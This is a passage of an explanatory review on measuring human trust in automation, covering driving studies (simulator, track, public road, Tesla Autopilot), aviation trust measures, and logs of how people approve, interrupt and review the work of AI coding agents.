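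For actual reliance, researchers would have to correlate people's delegation rates in one task with their rates in another. Biswas and colleagues' design would allow this, though none of their five hypotheses was about it. However, each rate would come from only ten decisions, which limits how high the correlation could be. If people's true delegation rates had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their observed rates would correlate at only about .5, even if each person's true rate were the same in both tasks. With 50 decisions per task, the correlation would be about .83.

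A task can produce a clear average effect and still measure individual differences unreliably. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2018) had people do well-established psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. These tasks are popular because they produce dependable average effects, but the consistency of individual scores between sessions ranged from 0 to .82. One reason for low consistency is that an average effect is easiest to detect when everyone responds in much the same way, which also makes people hardest to rank.

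For example, suppose a warning reduces how often people accept wrong advice by 20 percentage points on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, and random error in each person's measured effect has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 people, the average would have a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so nearly every repeat of the experiment would find the effect. But each person's measured effects in two sessions would correlate at only 9/(9 + 100), or about .08, across the group, so the size of a person's response in one session would barely predict its size in the next.

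Researchers who find a low correlation between reliance in two tasks should therefore also have participants repeat each task. If reliance correlates at .3 when participants repeat the same task, a correlation of .25 between different tasks suggests that people mostly kept their rank and the measure was noisy. If it correlates at .9 on repetition, the same .25 suggests that people's ranking changed between tasks.

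A stable ranking still wouldn't show that the measure reflects trust. Restless people may look around more than others in every task, so their gaze would be consistent between driving a car and reading AI advice even if it had nothing to do with trust. Neither Biswas and colleagues nor Soh and colleagues recorded gaze. To test whether a gaze measure generalises, researchers would need each person's gaze and reported trust in both tasks.

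## Observation in real use

In real use, people choose when to turn the automation on, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. Trust can affect that choice. A driver who doubts her car's automated steering may use it only on empty motorways, where there is little to watch for, while a more trusting driver also uses it in heavy traffic. A researcher who compared their glances whenever the automation was on might find that the doubtful driver watched the road less.

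### A real car at two speeds

Tests on a closed track keep the task fixed but use a real car. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021), 14 people with no experience of automated driving rode in a car that drove itself along a straight track at 30 or 50 km/h. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled them to take over. Until then they had either no side task or one of three: naming the colours of words on a phone, finding three screws in a bag of chocolate balls, or typing a text backwards. After all the drives, they rated their trust in each condition from 0 to 5. Each cell in the table gives the averages at 30 and 50 km/h.

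| Side task | Looks at the road per minute | Length of each look | Time to take over | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6 s, 15.8 s | 0.82 s, 0.76 s | 4.15, 4.15 |
| Finding screws | 3, 3 | 12.5 s, 11.7 s | 1.41 s, 1.38 s | 3.85, 3.54 |
| Naming colours | 15, 20 | 0.9 s, 1.1 s | 1.23 s, 1.13 s | 3.38, 3.00 |
| Typing backwards | 12, 14 | 0.7 s, 0.9 s | 1.60 s, 1.35 s | 2.92, 2.69 |

At the higher speed, people doing the two phone tasks looked at the road more often and for longer, and took over sooner. For colour naming, multiplying the averages suggests that the share of time spent looking at the road rose from about 21% to 38%. Trust did not differ significantly between the speeds, which is what sampling theory predicts if a failure at 50 km/h seems more serious but no more likely. But trust was slightly lower at 50 km/h in all three side tasks, and a real drop of that size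 could easily go undetected with 14 participants.

People trusted the car least when they were typing, which was also when they watched the road least, although looking away is usually read as a sign of trust. They probably looked away because typing required it, and felt uneasy because they couldn't see where they were going. They took over fastest with no side task, when their trust was highest, although a fast response is usually read as a sign of low trust. These differences in trust are uncertain. The overall test was not significant at either speed. Compared with doing nothing, trust was significantly lower for typing at 30 km/h and for all three tasks at 50 km/h, but none of these four results would remain significant after correcting for the three comparisons at each speed.

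The car was real, but the track had no other traffic and a supervisor in the passenger seat was ready to take control, so the danger was much smaller than on a public road.

### Drivers on public roads

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on public roads around Delft and Rotterdam while an experimenter in the back seat asked them to rate their trust every 40 seconds. The drivers overruled the car's lane centring 3.1 times a minute, but they rated their trust in the automation at about 65% on average, and conflicts with the car did not affect the rating. This model can't stay in its lane without the driver's help, so steering against it is part of ordinary use and not necessarily a sign of distrust.

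Bodily signals were of little use on the road. Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but Stapel and colleagues could distinguish its response from the baseline in fewer than half the cases. A trained classifier could not identify individual events from the signals. Ten of the 30 drivers could not use the eye tracker because they needed their own glasses to drive safely.

Safety precautions can affect gaze. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, participants sat in a car that seemed to drive itself on public roads, but a second person was secretly driving it. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) report that participants directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road in this mode and 75.4% when they drove themselves. The researchers had told participants that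 the second person was there as a safety precaution, and they warn that this may have made people feel safe enough to look away for longer. If so, participants' gaze partly reflected trust in that person rather than in the automation.

### A month with Autopilot

Naturalistic studies record people's everyday driving, usually with cameras in the car and no experimenter. Several have examined driving with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, and found that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than without it.

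This difference can appear immediately. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners and found that they looked down and at the central screen more often as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Their trust is unlikely to have risen at that moment. They may have already trusted the system, or needed to look at the road less because they were no longer steering.

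In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts telling them to apply force to the steering wheel. If a driver ignored an alert, it escalated, and the car eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

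| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |

A researcher might conclude from the number of first-stage alerts that drivers had come to trust Autopilot more, and from the number of escalated alerts that they had come to trust it less. Mueller and colleagues think drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and how long they could safely ignore them. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. A month of driving could teach drivers a car's rules and also lead them to trust it, and the study can't separate the two because it did not measure trust.

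The glance results depend on which area of interest is measured. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, while the share spent looking at the central display fell by 8 points. The share spent looking at the road must have changed little, so a researcher who recorded only that would have missed the shift. These figures cover only the seconds around alerts, and about a third of the first-stage recordings had no usable gaze data, for reasons such as darkness and sunglasses.

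The car measured engagement more crudely than the cameras did, inferring from the force on the wheel whether the driver was holding it. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. In 126 cases, drivers stopped an alert by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

### Simulator and road compared

*Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective* (2019) compared rides in real traffic with rides in a simulator. In each setting, passengers rode once with a human driver and once with the car driving itself. The researchers recorded trust ratings and how often passengers looked at places that matter for safety, such as the road and the steering wheel.

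Passengers looked at these places more when the car drove itself, and this difference was larger on the road than in the simulator. Trust ratings, by contrast, depended on who was driving mainly in the simulator, where passengers reported less trust in the self-driving car. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about whether people trusted the automation less, depending on the measure and the setting. Real danger may have given passengers a reason to watch the road even when their ratings were similar. Driving style, which the researchers varied only in the simulator, affected ratings but not gaze.

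The correlations between gaze and trust were also smaller than in recent studies of drivers. This may be because a passenger can do little about what she sees. A driver can brake if she spots a hazard, so looking is more useful to her, and how useful depends on how much she trusts the car.

Response times also differ between simulators and the road. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a study in which drivers on the road switched between automated and manual control about 30% faster than a similar group in a simulator. A researcher who used a cut-off from simulator data to identify over-trusting drivers by their slow responses would find too few of them on the road.

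Some relations with gaze can have the same direction in a simulator and on the road. Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, recorded 380 people in a simulator and 241 others on city streets, all driving manually. In both groups, more experienced drivers had higher gaze transition entropy and lower stationary entropy. The study didn't measure trust, but it gives another reason for caution about using entropy to measure it, because unpredictable gaze may come from driving experience.

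### Choosing measures for the cockpit

A measure also has to be practical for people at work. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, reviewed ten years of research for measures that would suit military aviation, including questionnaires, bodily signals and behaviour. Aeromedical scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how appropriate each measure was for operational use. The review recommended 28 measures and another 23 with caution, and rejected 6 for lack of evidence.

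Pilots are well placed to judge whether a measure would get in the way during a flight, but their approval doesn't show that it would reflect trust in flight. The review calls for further research on how well the measures perform in operation. A year later, Ranes and other colleagues published an experiment with Army aviators in which two questionnaires failed to predict use of the automation. That result shows why such research is needed, although the experiment took place in a simulation.

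### Usage logs of AI agents

Software companies can observe reliance on a much larger scale because their products record what users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running programs. Users can approve each action or let the agent act without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
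|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the increases in automatic approval and interruption together as a change in how people supervise, although the first alone would suggest that trust grows with experience and the second that it falls. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Suppose that two users each object to something the agent tries to do in 10% of turns. The one who approves actions individually may never interrupt, while the one who has turned on automatic approval may interrupt in 10% of turns.

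People also interrupt for reasons other than distrust. The company's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, had received enough help to continue alone in 7%, and had changed the requirements in 5%.

The rise in automatic approval could occur even if no user changed their behaviour. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the start. If all 20 keep using the product but 50 of the other 80 stop, the rate among remaining users rises from 20% to 40%. Anthropic also suggests that some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences, since it required approval by default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

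Changes to default settings or company policy can abruptly change how much people appear to rely on automation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), on 14 August 2026 the company began starting new sessions on several plans in a mode where an automated check replaces most requests for approval. One customer, Garner Health, made this mode the default for all 550 employees. A researcher comparing logs from July and September would find that people approved far fewer actions themselves, even if their trust had not changed.

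Before the change, users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, and users can most easily change what they want when they review a plan, so the difference doesn't imply that they trusted the agent's actions and distrusted its plans. Anthropic also suggests that many people approved actions out of habit.

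Code review provides a longer record of individual people. AI agents propose changes to shared software projects, and a person decides whether to approve them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over seven months. Between each reviewer's earlier and later periods, the overall approval rate for the agents' changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over the same months, the rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

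Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviewing experience than in the first. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue rather than deliberating, so the increase doesn't necessarily suggest growing doubt.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, work pressure, and habit. They favour habit because people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They think people who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting as closely. That argument is weak, because someone with good reason to expect fewer mistakes also has less reason to check, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved, so they could not rule out justified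 trust.

Even choosing what to count in a comment is difficult. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that some reviewers focus on naming and others on tests or documentation, and that no single fixed feature could track them all.

### When the reason matters

For safety, reviewers' behaviour can matter more than the attitude behind it. Yu and colleagues point out that reviewers approve more code with less scrutiny, whatever the cause.

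This is a good argument for measuring behaviour, but the behaviour has to affect safety. The 97% approval rate doesn't show how often people approve dangerous actions. To measure that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, and Anthropic was using the result to justify its new default.

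The reason for the behaviour also affects what should be done about it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code. This could help if reviewers approve code out of habit. If they are overworked, they need fewer reviews. If the code has improved, rotation would replace reviewers who have learned where to look with people who haven't.
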